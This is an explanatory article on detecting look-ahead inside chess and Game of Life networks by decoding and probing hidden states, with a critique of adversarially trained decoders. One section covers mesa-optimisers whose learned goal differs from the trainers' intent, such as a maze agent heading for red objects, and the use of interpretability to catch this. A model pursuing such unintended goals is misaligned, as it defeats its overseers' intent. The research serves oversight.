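# Detecting planning inside game-playing neural networks by decoding their hidden states

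## What it means for a game-playing network to plan

A neural network that plays chess takes in a position and outputs a move. It computes the move using numbers that no programmer chose; a training procedure adjusted them until the moves became good. The network may work out where a move leads before choosing it, as a human player does, or it may react to familiar features of the present position without representing a later one. Both kinds of network can produce the same moves, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by examining their internal numbers. In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) fed these numbers to a decoder, a network that draws a grid, and checked whether future states appeared in the drawing. The method worked on networks that predict Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, but failed on a larger chess network.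 How to interpret that failure depends on what counts as planning and on where in a chess program the planning happens.

### Networks, hidden states and engines

In outline, a network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The first layer receives the position. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, receives a chess position as 119 grids of eight by eight squares (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). One grid has a 1 wherever the player to move has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else. Other grids do the same for the rest of both sides' pieces, and the remainder cover the seven preceding positions and details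 such as castling rights.

A hidden state is the set of numbers a network holds at an intermediate layer while it processes one input. In a recurrent network, which runs the same layers several times, it can also be the set held at an intermediate time step. Hidden states are large. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a 15-layer network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Each layer outputs 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 49,152 in all, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them.

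One trip from the first layer to the last is a pass. A policy network gives a probability for each legal move in a single pass. AlphaZero's network does this and also estimates who is winning:

(**p**, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position, θ is the set of weights, **p** is the list of move probabilities, and v is a number from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win) that estimates the result.

AlphaZero chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a separate program that runs outside the network and explores lines of play, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability in **p**. MCTS keeps a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves, and it uses the rules of chess to compute the position after each move. Each simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree, favoring moves with a high network probability, good values so far and few earlier visits.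 When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, it runs the network there and averages the resulting v into the record of every move along the path. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training. After the simulations, the search converts the visit counts at the root into new move probabilities, and in matches AlphaZero plays the most visited move. It examines about 80,000 positions a second in chess, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional engine it defeated.

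*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that search of this kind can overturn the network's initial evaluation, since a promising move may turn out to allow a strong reply. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how much search improves play. They gave several programs 10,000 chess puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if the program found the whole sequence of moves. AlphaZero's policy network alone solved 56.1%. With 400 MCTS simulations per move, AlphaZero solved 95.6%, and its Elo rating in a tournament among the programs rose from 1777 to 2470. Leela gained less because its policy network was already stronger. Leela solved 88.6% of the puzzles without search and 99.6% with it.

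Much of AlphaZero's strength comes from a search whose tree is an ordinary data structure in memory, so a programmer can print every line of play in it. It is puzzling that the networks play so well without this search. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. It scores each legal move in one pass, without a search program, and solved 95.4% of the puzzles. It cannot have memorized the answers position by position, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions occurred in its training data.

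AlphaZero's training rule gives a reason to take internal search seriously. Training lowers this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result v with the game's actual result z, and the last keeps the weights small. The middle term is smallest when the network's move probabilities **p** equal **π**, the probabilities produced by MCTS. Training therefore pushes the network to reproduce in one pass what the outer search needed 800 simulations to compute. A network could come close to this by storing a very large number of patterns, by doing some look-ahead of its own between its first and last layers, or by combining the two. The fact that AlphaZero searches does not show which of these the network does, because the known search happens outside the network.

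### Planning, look-ahead and search

Planning, in the broad sense, means choosing an action by considering its future consequences. One narrower form is look-ahead, the use of information about specific future moves or positions to choose the present move. Search is look-ahead that compares several possible lines of play and picks the best. A network can therefore look ahead without searching if it considers only one line. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. They define a plan as a sequence of actions from a start state to a goal state, and a search as a process that considers many plans and selects one by some criterion. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead inside Leela's policy network but state that they did not test for search.

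Both differ from pattern recognition, which a knight fork in chess can illustrate. A knight fork is a position in which one knight attacks two enemy pieces at once. The opponent can usually save only one of them, so forks tend to win material. A network could learn to favour forks from their geometry alone, which is a knight with two valuable pieces each a knight's jump away. This pattern is visible on the current board or after one knight move, so the network can learn that it is good without representing what the opponent does next.

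In a puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. The knight move is the only winning move in the position, but it appears to give the knight away for nothing. Counting each player's turn as one move, the rook move is the third, and it justifies the first. A player who finds the sacrifice by calculation has to represent the rook on h4 before moving the knight.

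Even so, finding the sacrifice does not prove that the network calculated. A network that met thousands of similar attacks in training could have learned to recognise this arrangement of knight, pawn and rook and play the sacrifice. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of a bottle cap. It reliably keeps water in the bottle without running any search, because its designer already did the searching. They argue that whether a system optimises depends on its internal algorithm and cannot be determined from its behaviour.

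### Simulation without a choice: the Game of Life

A network can also represent the future and still not plan. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, shows how. It runs on a grid of square cells, each of them live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all cells change together, one step at a time:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive. With fewer or more, it dies.
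- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. Otherwise it stays dead.

Take a row of three live cells on an empty grid:

```
. . . . .          . . . . .
. . . . .          . . # . .
. # # # .    →     . . # . .
. . . . .          . . # . .
. . . . .          . . . . .
```

The two end cells have one live neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so both come alive, while every other dead cell touches at most two and stays dead. The row has become a column, and one more step turns it back into a row.

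Suppose someone trains a network to take in the first state of a Life grid and predict the fourth. Wichers and colleagues reasoned that the easiest way to do this may be to learn the rules and apply them repeatedly, in which case the second and third states would exist only in the network's hidden states. Such a network simulates, because it represents what will happen, but it does not plan, because it has nothing to choose. Life has no players and no winning condition, and the fourth state follows from the first whatever the network computes. Wichers and colleagues contrast this network with an agent at a fork in a maze. The agent might represent the scene after a left turn and use that representation to decide which way to go.

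They picked Life because anyone can compute the true second and third states and check what a decoder recovers against them. In chess, nobody knows beforehand which positions, if any, a network has represented.

### Decoding, probing and intervening

A board decoder turns a hidden state into a complete picture of a position or grid. The researcher need not guess in advance which future to look for, because a person can judge whether the picture makes sense. If it doesn't, the researcher can't tell from the picture alone whether the network holds no imagined position at that point or holds one in a form the decoder did not learn to decode.

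A probe is a small model, often a linear one, trained to predict a single chosen quantity from hidden states, such as the square where a piece will land two turns later. The researcher collects many positions for which the answer is known, trains the probe on some and tests it on the rest. A high score shows that the information can be extracted from the hidden states. A low score is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a different probe might find it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, also relays the warning that a complex probe may infer features the network does not use. In chess, the present position determines the best line of play, so a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the rook's checkmate from the locations of the pieces alone. One safeguard, which Jenner and colleagues used, is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random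 weights. If it does nearly as well there, its score comes mostly from its own computation rather than from what the network learned.

Even when a probe is simple and the controls are good, the network may not use the information that the probe decodes. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this as the difference between availability and causal use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), in its review of the method, notes that a hidden state can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe may also pick up something that only correlates with the plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) gives an example from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Earlier probes had given weight both to the parts of the network that hold its planned path and to parts whose activity only correlated with it.

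To find out what information a network uses, a researcher has to interfere with it. The main tool is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some of a network's internal numbers during one run with numbers saved from a run on a different input, then observing the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum sentence again but replaces the hidden state at one layer and one word with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the transplanted numbers were enough to cause the shift.

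Jenner and colleagues instead run the network on a puzzle it solves and replace some of its hidden-state values with values from a slightly altered board, such as one with a piece added or removed. If the probability of the winning move collapses, the network needed information in the values that were replaced. If the altered board differs too much from the original, nearly every hidden state changes and the patch reveals nothing specific about look-ahead. Patching also shows where information is, but not what it represents. A large effect at the square h4 could mean that the values there represent a future rook move or some present feature of the square. A probe can help distinguish these possibilities, so the best evidence combines both methods.

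### Why the contents of a plan matter for safety

Much of the interest in internal planning comes from a worry that a network may pursue a goal its trainers did not intend. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training is itself a search over possible weights, and it could produce a network that is also an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser. Nobody specifies this network's objective directly. It is whatever happened to give good results in training, so it may differ from the one the trainers had in mind. Their example is an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its behaviour in the training mazes would not show which. In a maze with a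 blue door and some red objects that are not doors, it may navigate competently to the wrong place. A researcher who could read the states the agent considers, and how it scores them, might discover the wrong goal before the agent acted on it. Garriga-Alonso (2023), in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, hypothesised that a planning network holds candidate plans together with evaluations of how good they are, and that probes could detect both.

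## Reading hidden states with a decoder trained on the input

Training a decoder normally requires examples of the correct output. There are none for the states a network considers internally, because nobody knows which states those are. Wichers and colleagues instead trained a decoder on a state they knew, the grid the network receives as input. The decoder learned to reconstruct that grid from the network's hidden state for it. They then applied the same decoder to hidden states further along in the network and examined the output. *Visualizing neural network planning* (Wichers, 2024), a post that accompanied the paper, presents this as a way to detect planning inside a network.

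### From the input to a decoded grid

The Game of Life network has three parts. An encoder E takes the first grid, s₁, which has a 1 for each live cell and a 0 for each dead one, and turns it into a hidden state. A block of recurrent layers R transforms the hidden state, and the network runs this block several times with the same weights. A decoder D turns the last hidden state into a grid again. All three are convolutional, which means that they compute the numbers for each cell from the numbers at nearby cells and use the same weights everywhere on the grid. With three runs of R, the whole computation is:

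h₀ = E(s₁)
h₁ = R(h₀)
h₂ = R(h₁)
h₃ = R(h₂)
predicted s₄ = D(h₃)

Each training example pairs a first grid, usually random, with the grid that Life's rules produce from it three steps later. The network never receives the second or third grid, s₂ or s₃. After training, the researchers compute D(h₁) and D(h₂), which the network never does. If the network applies the rules once per run of R, these should be pictures of s₂ and s₃. The researchers leave out D(h₀) and D(h₃) because training has already pushed them to match the first and last grids.

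For the row of three live cells described earlier, D(h₁) should show a column and D(h₂) a row. That pattern would be a poor test on its own because it repeats every two steps. A row at h₂ could be the correct third state or a leftover copy of the input. A random grid rarely returns to its starting state after two steps, so a match there is better evidence.

### The three training signals

Training begins with two losses. Both are squared differences, added up over the cells of the grid:

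L_prediction = ‖D(h₃) − s₄‖²
L_autoencoder = ‖D(h₀) − s₁‖²

The prediction loss compares the network's final answer with the true fourth grid. All three parts help produce that answer, so this loss changes the weights of all three. For the autoencoder loss, the first grid goes through the encoder and then directly to the decoder, skipping R, so this loss changes only the weights of the encoder and decoder. Wichers and colleagues train on the average of the two losses.

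Without the autoencoder loss, the encoder could use any code that R can process, and the decoder would only have to work on R's last output. With it, the same decoder has to work on both h₀ and h₃, so these two hidden states need compatible formats. Wichers and colleagues hoped that the hidden states in between would have compatible formats too. R's shared weights also encourage this, because R receives h₀, h₁ and h₂ in turn, and if these held grids in three different codes, the same weights would have to apply Life's rules in all three. The autoencoder loss also limits how much of the prediction the decoder can do by itself, since a decoder that moved every grid forward by one step would get s₁ wrong.

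The third signal, the adversarial loss, comes in a second stage, after the encoder and the recurrent layers have finished training. It uses a method called a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. Here one of them is the decoder. The other is a discriminator C, which receives a grid and estimates the probability that it is a real Life grid rather than a decoded one. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, give the usual form of the objective. With s for a real grid and h for a hidden state, it is:

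min over D, max over C:  𝔼[log C(s)] + 𝔼[log(1 − C(D(h)))]

Training adjusts C to raise this quantity by giving high probabilities to real grids and low ones to decoded grids. It adjusts D to lower the quantity by producing grids to which C gives high probabilities. This stage still uses the first two losses, but all three now change only the decoder.

| Loss | What it compares | Weights it changes in the first stage | Weights it changes in the second stage |
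|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Decoded last hidden state with the true last grid | Encoder, recurrent layers, decoder | Decoder |
| Autoencoder | Decoded encoder output with the first grid | Encoder, decoder | Decoder |
| Adversarial | Decoded grids with real grids, through the discriminator | Not in use | Decoder |

The adversarial stage therefore changes only the pictures, not the hidden states. In the first stage, however, the autoencoder loss shapes the network under study. A researcher who starts from a network someone else trained, as Wichers did with chess, can fit a decoder to it but cannot use this loss to push its hidden states towards a decodable format.

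### What has to hold for the method to work

A decoder outputs a grid whatever numbers it receives. That grid shows a state the network is considering only if four conditions hold.

1. The network represents future states at all. It might instead get from the first grid to the last by shortcuts that never pass through the states between. The decoded picture would then probably resemble the input, if the hidden state still carries the input, or it would be a blur or a scatter of cells that matches no state.

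2. Each future state sits whole at one layer or time step. A network could update one region of the grid before another, or hold two candidate chess moves at once. The picture would then be a mixture, with the left half from one moment and the right half from the next, or with one queen showing faintly on two squares.

3. The shared-format assumption holds, so that the network represents an imagined state in the same form as its input. If it fails, the future state may be there in full and the picture may still be noise. The post that introduced the logit lens, *interpreting GPT*, describes how this could happen in a language model. Each layer could rotate its list of numbers in some arbitrary way before doing anything else. No information would be lost, but a decoder built for the original axes would output nonsense.

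4. The decoder works on hidden states it did not meet in training. Even in the right format, a middle layer may hold unusually large values, or intermediate results that the encoder's output never contains. The errors would probably be systematic, with the same pieces appearing or vanishing across many different positions.

A wrong picture does not show which of these assumptions failed, but work on language models suggests that the last two often fail. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) applied the output layers of several language models to their earlier hidden states. In one model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, the guesses favoured certain words regardless of the text. At most layers, the average guess differed from the average final output by 4 to 5 bits, whereas the final outputs of a small and a much larger model from another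 family differed by 0.0068 bits. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top guess at more than half the layers was often the word the model had received. A board decoder with that fault would draw the current position at many layers, whether or not the network was looking ahead.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they try to reconstruct what a person is imagining from brain scans. They usually train the decoder on scans of people looking at pictures and then apply it to scans of people imagining them. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) compares published results for five such decoders. Accuracy fell by between 5.9 and 26.1 percentage points from seen to imagined pictures, and the ranking of the decoders changed. Zhang and colleagues do not treat this as a controlled benchmark, but the comparison suggests that success on the input is a poor guide to success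 on imagined content. Neuroscientists can tell a person which picture to imagine and score the reconstruction against it, but researchers cannot tell a chess network which line to consider.

### What the adversarial loss rewards

The adversarial loss is meant to help when the format of an imagined state differs slightly from the format of the input. But it rewards grids that look real, whether or not they are correct. Wichers and colleagues state this limitation.

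Squared error and an adversarial loss lead the decoder to draw uncertain cells differently. Suppose that, given the hidden state, a cell has a 30% chance of being live. Under squared error the best output is 0.3, which has an expected loss of 0.21, while an output of 0 has an expected loss of 0.3. The decoder therefore learns to draw the cell grey, and a researcher can see from the grey that the hidden state does not determine whether the cell is live. No real Life grid contains a grey cell, so a discriminator can easily reject such a picture. Under the adversarial loss the decoder therefore learns to draw the cell as clearly live or clearly dead, and the researcher can no longer tell from the picture that the hidden state lacks this information.

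The adversarial loss also doesn't tie a particular picture to a particular hidden state. If a decoder got every intermediate grid right and its pictures were then shuffled among the hidden states, the discriminator would receive the same collection of grids and the adversarial loss would not change. Zhu and colleagues make this argument about translating photographs into paintings, where infinitely many mappings produce the same overall collection of outputs. They add that training on the adversarial loss alone often ends with every input mapped to a single output. In the Life network, the other two losses directly constrain the decoder at h₀ and h₃. If h₁ and h₂ are in nearly the same format as h₀ and h₃, those losses also constrain how the decoder treats them. The more their format differs, the more the adversarial loss alone determines the picture.

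Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, measured the effect on brain scans. They trained networks to convert one type of MRI image into another, varying the share of training targets that contained a tumour from 0% to 100%. They then converted 300 new scans, about half of them with tumours, and used a classifier to detect tumours in the results. With CycleGAN, the adversarial method of Zhu and colleagues, the classifier found tumours in more of the converted scans when more of the training targets contained them. The network had removed tumours from sick brains and added them to healthy ones. A network trained only on the pixel-by-pixel difference from the correct image showed the least bias, though it also failed on tumours when its training targets contained none. The classifier was right only 80% of the time,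 but the pattern is also visible in the images. In the same way, a chess decoder trained adversarially to match real positions would learn to draw one king for each side even from a hidden state with no information about the kings.

A decoder can also produce a convincing picture when its input carries no information. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) tested a published method that reconstructs the picture a person saw from scans of their brain. The researchers shuffled the scan data, which destroyed any link to the picture. The method still gave convincing reconstructions when they generated five images for each picture and kept the best, as the original study had done. The small decoder of a Life network can invent far less than the large pretrained image generator this method uses. But choosing the best of five also contributed to the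 result, and a researcher who decodes every layer of a chess network and shows the most sensible board is making the same kind of selection.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, give a formula for how much a convincing output is worth. Write T for "the hidden state contains a future position" and C for "the decoded picture is convincing". The strength of the evidence is the ratio

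Λ = Pr(C | T) / Pr(C | not T)

and a ratio of 1 means that the picture is no evidence either way. Take the illustrative values they use. If a convincing picture appears 90% of the time when the target is present and 2% of the time when it is absent, the ratio is 45. Now let the researcher make 20 independent attempts, one per layer for example, and report the best. The chance of at least one convincing picture with the target absent becomes 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the ratio drops to about 3. Adversarial training can do similar damage without any selection, by raising that 2% directly.

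The adversarial step may still be useful. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that later processing cannot add information about the target but can avoid losing some. A decoder slightly mismatched to h₁ loses some of the information in h₁, and retraining the decoder may recover it. In most of the Life set-ups that Wichers and colleagues compared, adversarial training brought the decoded grids closer to the true ones, which they could establish only because they had the true grids. In chess, a board that became tidier after adversarial training might reflect the hidden state more accurately, or it might only look more plausible.

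Kamitani and Shirakawa propose measuring how often convincing outputs appear when the target is absent. For a board decoder, that could mean shuffling the numbers in the hidden states across many positions, decoding the result and counting the plausible boards. Another possible check is based on CycleGAN, which trains a second network to turn each translated image back into the original. The researcher would re-encode the decoded grid and compare the result with the original hidden state. A mismatch would cast doubt on the decoding, but a match would be weaker evidence in its favor because, as Cohen and colleagues note, such a loop does not guarantee a correct mapping.

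*InversionView* (2024) addresses the same difficulty with a decoder that generates many inputs, each of which would produce nearly the same hidden state. The researcher then looks for what these inputs have in common. If a chess network had kept the attack on the king but dropped the position of a distant pawn, the pawn's position would vary between samples, whereas a single decoded board would have to show it in one place.

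### The logit lens and labelled probes

The closest relative of the method is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. GPT-2, the language model in that post, turns each word or piece of a word into a list of 1,600 numbers and passes it through 48 layers. It then converts the last list into a score, called a logit, for each of 50,257 possible next words or pieces. The logit lens applies this last conversion to the lists from earlier layers:

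LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm[h] W

LayerNorm rescales the numbers, and W is the model's own output matrix. For a text that ran "We train GPT-3, an aut", decoding the middle layers gave "oreceptor", and decoding later ones gave the correct "oregressive". The post says decoding works partly because each layer adds its result to the list it received, h + F(h), so the numbers tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next.

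The logit lens and the board decoder both apply a decoder to hidden states it was not built for, so both work only if the hidden states keep the same format. The logit lens recovers the answer the network would produce if it stopped at a given layer, which in chess would be a move. The board decoder is supposed to recover a board position that the network represents on the way to its answer. A network could compute its move early without representing any later position, and the logit lens would still show the move.

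The logit lens also has a fix for mismatched formats, called the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues developed it after finding that the plain logit lens fails on several models. It adds a small trained correction for each layer, h → Ah + b, with A and b chosen to bring the decoded guess as close as possible to the model's own final output. This training is better grounded than an adversarial loss because the target is known for every text. Wichers and colleagues had no such target for intermediate chess positions, so they could train only for plausibility. Belrose and colleagues also found that removing the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output.

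A probe trained on labelled future states, such as the move that a strong engine expects two turns later, gets its target from outside the network, so the researcher can measure how often the probe is wrong. But someone has to choose the set of labels beforehand, as a teaching page by the Bau Lab notes about probes in general. If the network evaluated and rejected a different line, a probe for the engine's line would not find it. A board decoder could in principle show the rejected line, but the researcher would have no label to check the picture against.

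## What the decoder recovers from Game of Life predictors

In the Game of Life, unlike in chess, researchers can check a decoder's pictures against the true intermediate grids. Wichers and colleagues did this for a recurrent convolutional network that predicts a later grid. Their accompanying post describes a separate experiment in which a different kind of network predicts only the number of live cells. The two experiments measure success differently, so their numbers are not comparable.

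### A network that predicts a later grid

Wichers and colleagues score the pictures decoded from the intermediate hidden states, which are h₁ and h₂ in a network that predicts the fourth grid. They round every cell in a picture to live or dead, with 0.5 as the dividing line. A picture matches a true grid if the two agree on at least 95% of cells. The first picture to match a given grid earns one point, and any further picture that matches the same grid earns half a point. For a sequence of m grids, counting the first and last, and n decoded hidden states, the score is:

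score = Σᵢ Σⱼ f(D(hᵢ), sⱼ) / min(n, m − 2)

Here f is the number of points picture i earns for grid j, and j runs over the m − 2 grids between the first and the last.

Suppose D(h₁) agrees with the second grid on 97% of cells, while D(h₂) agrees with the second grid on 96% and with the third on 90%. D(h₁) earns one point. D(h₂) earns nothing for the third grid and only half a point for the second, because D(h₁) has already matched it. The sequence has four grids, so the score is 1.5 / min(2, 2) = 0.75. The score ignores order, so pictures that showed the third grid and then the second would score 1. Wichers and colleagues chose to ignore order because it is unclear which picture should match which grid when the network takes more or fewer steps than Life does.

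They averaged the score over 10,000 sequences for each training run and then over runs:

| Life steps | Network steps | Autoencoder loss | Shared weights | Runs | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes | 6 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes | 42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes | 33 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 3 | No | Yes | 22 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | No | 20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | Yes | 16 | 0.73 |
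| 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes | 22 | 0.74 |

With both the autoencoder loss and shared weights, the decoder recovered almost every intermediate grid, although the network was never trained on those grids. Removing the autoencoder loss cut the score at three steps from 0.99 to 0.56, and giving each step its own weights instead cut it to 0.40. The paper has no result for networks that lacked both. Those networks would be the closest Life equivalent of a ready-made chess network, which has separate weights for each layer and was trained without an autoencoder loss.

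The last two rows have different maximum scores. With two Life steps and three network steps, two pictures can match the single intermediate grid, so the maximum is 1.5, and the networks reached about half of it. With three Life steps and two network steps, there is only one picture, which normally matches one true grid or none, so 0.74 means it matched in roughly three quarters of the sequences. Although this network has to cover three Life steps in two runs of the same layers, its middle hidden state still tended to decode as a real grid rather than something halfway between two.

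Adversarial training of the decoder was important for that result, raising the mean score from 0.15 to 0.71 with three Life steps and two network steps, and from 0.11 to 0.40 in the networks without shared weights. The gain was smaller with two Life steps and three network steps, from 0.58 to 0.65. In ten runs without the autoencoder loss, the score barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.43. The adversarial loss does not directly reward correct grids, so the rise to 0.71 means the hidden states already contained most of the information and the plain decoder failed to recover it.

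A retrained decoder might also compute part of a Life step itself and so output a grid that the network never represented. Networks with one layer each in the encoder and decoder scored 0.14 higher than networks with three layers in each, which makes this less likely, because a decoder that did much of the computation would probably benefit from extra layers.

Wichers and colleagues also trained 15 networks on three Life steps and recorded when each decoded grid reached 98% similarity to the true one. On average, the second grid reached that level 5,533 training steps before the fourth, and the third reached it 2,773 steps before the fourth. They think the network learns the intermediate grids first because it uses them to compute the last one. The order alone is weak support for this. In a network that applies a rule repeatedly, errors build up from one step to the next, so earlier grids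 would reach any fixed accuracy sooner. But these networks did produce accurate second and third grids, which a network that computed the fourth grid directly would not need to do at any point in training.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The analysis of networks with equal numbers of steps includes only those that reached 99% training accuracy on the last grid, which is not typical of networks trained on this task. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) trained convolutional networks on one to five Life steps, with a million random grids for each network and 64 networks for most designs. They had already worked out by hand weights that solve the task perfectly, so they knew that even their smallest design could do it. Only about 4.7% of the smallest networks learned one step, and none learned two or more. More than half learned two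 steps once the layers had at least four times the minimum number of filters. For three to five steps, no more than half succeeded even with 24 times the minimum. Some of the failed networks predicted that every cell would be dead, whatever the input. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) also trained minimal networks, and none of them learned three or more steps.

More recent architectures can fail too. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) reports that a transformer with a common position encoding ran Life correctly in 39.1% of its attempts. Its errors were concentrated at the edges, where the grid wraps around.

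Leaving out networks that cannot predict the last grid is reasonable, because a network can fail at that task without representing the earlier grids. The 0.99 figure therefore applies only to successful predictors, and we can't infer from it what a decoder would recover from a network that is right most of the time.

For each run, Wichers and colleagues also reported the better of two scores, from decoders with and without adversarial training. In the networks with two Life steps and three network steps, the two decoders averaged 0.58 and 0.65, but the better score from each run averaged 0.73. They chose the better decoder by comparing the pictures with the true grids, which nobody could do for a chess network. The paper does not give separate averages for the networks that scored 0.99, but with a score that high, at least one decoder almost certainly worked in nearly every run.

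The paper also gives no baseline for how similar the grids are to each other or to a blank picture. It is possible to work out part of this from the rules. Suppose each cell of a large grid starts live with probability d, independently of the rest. A cell is live one step later if it has exactly three live neighbours, or if it is live and has exactly two:

P(live after one step) = 56d³(1 − d)⁵ + 28d³(1 − d)⁶

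If half the cells start live at random, about 27% are live after one step. A blank grid would then match the grid after one step on about 73% of cells, and a copy of the starting grid would match it on about 55%. A decoded grid needs 95% agreement to count as a match, so the high scores could not come from blank grids or copies of the input.

On sparse or crowded grids, however, a blank picture would usually count as a match. If 10% of the cells start live, fewer than 5% are live one step later. The result is similar at 80%, because nearly every cell dies of overcrowding. Springer and Kenyon drew each grid's density uniformly between 0 and 1, so a blank picture would match the second grid in about 40% of sequences. Wichers and colleagues generated cells at random but do not give the density, and they sometimes ran Life's rules on the first grid to produce more interesting patterns. The scores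 near 1 would exceed any plausible baseline, but the scores of 0.40 and 0.56 are harder to interpret without one.

*Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of one-dimensional automata, includes a baseline of this kind. It compares language models' predictions of the next row of cells with the guess that the row will be the same as the last. Several models did no better than this guess.

The autoencoder loss and the shared weights also made success likelier, because both pushed the hidden states towards one format. In fact, decoding h₁ is the same computation as running the network for one step instead of three and taking its answer:

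D(h₁) = D(R(E(s₁)))

The near-perfect scores therefore mean that a network trained only on three steps also works as a one-step and a two-step predictor. This is good evidence that its recurrent layers learned something very close to Life's rule. It does not prove that the rest of the computation depends only on the decoded grid, because h₁ might carry other information that the decoder ignores. One could test this by replacing h₁ with E(s₂), a fresh encoding of the true second grid. If the network still predicted the fourth grid correctly, the encoded second grid would be enough for the remaining steps. Wichers and colleagues report no such test.

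### A network that predicts only a count

The accompanying post describes a harder test. The network is an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps from one step to the next. It takes in the first grid and predicts how many cells will be live after a given number of Life steps, so it doesn't have to output a grid.

An encoder turns the first grid into a hidden state, the LSTM runs for several steps, and a small counting network turns the last hidden state into a number. The counting network also learns to count the live cells in the first grid from the encoder's output, which encourages the LSTM to use the same format throughout. The decoder learns to reconstruct only the first grid, and an adversarial loss trains it to make its other pictures look like Life grids. Because the decoder never trains on the last grid, decoding that grid is a test here, unlike in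 the paper.

The table gives the mean correlation between the decoded and true grids, excluding the first grid, for each combination of Life steps and LSTM steps that the post covers. The number of training runs is in brackets. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

| | 2 LSTM steps | 3 LSTM steps | 4 LSTM steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Life steps | 0.79 (8 runs) | 0.81 (5 runs) | 0.73 (9 runs) |
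| 3 Life steps | 0.93 (7 runs) | 0.76 (8 runs) | 0.76 (4 runs) |
| 4 Life steps | – | 0.86 (3 runs) | – |

There is no clear trend. The two highest values come from LSTMs with fewer steps than Life, which might seem the hardest cases, but each combination has only three to nine runs, so the differences could easily be noise.

To get a sense of these values, assume that 27% of cells are live in both the true grid and the decoded one, and that a share e of the cells is wrong. The correlation is then

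r = 1 − e / (2 × 0.27 × 0.73)

A correlation of 0.93 corresponds to about 3% of cells being wrong, and 0.73 to about 11%. Only the first would count as a match by the paper's 95% standard. So the decoder recovered less accurate grids from the LSTM than from the best convolutional networks. The LSTM grids were still much better than copies of the input, since a random half-live grid has a correlation of only about 0.12 with the next grid. The post gives no such baseline, and consecutive grids later in a sequence may be more alike.

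In one example with a correlation of 0.87, the second and third decoded pictures closely resemble the second Life grid, and the fourth somewhat resembles the final grid. The LSTM seems to have used two of its steps for one step of Life. Without the adversarial loss, the decoded cells had values between live and dead.

These results are less precise than the paper's, but they bear more directly on whether networks represent states they were not trained to output. A network could produce a rough count without representing a grid, by estimating the density of the first grid and applying something like the formula above. The LSTMs evidently did more than this, because a density estimate gives no information about which cells are live. However, training the counting network on both the first and last hidden states partly set the format in advance.

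### Correct predictions that skip the states in between

In both experiments, the researchers expected the network to compute the intermediate grids because repeating the rule seemed the easiest way to reach the last one. Whether repetition is the easiest way depends on the rule. A cellular automaton is a grid or row of cells that all change at once, each according to its own state and its neighbours' states. In some automata, a network can predict a later state perfectly without computing the states before it.

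Rule 90 is an example. It runs on a row of cells, and each cell becomes the XOR of its two neighbours, which means that it is live if exactly one of them was live. From a single live cell, two steps look like this:

```
start     . . . . # . . . .
1 step    . . . # . # . . .
2 steps   . . # . . . # . .
```

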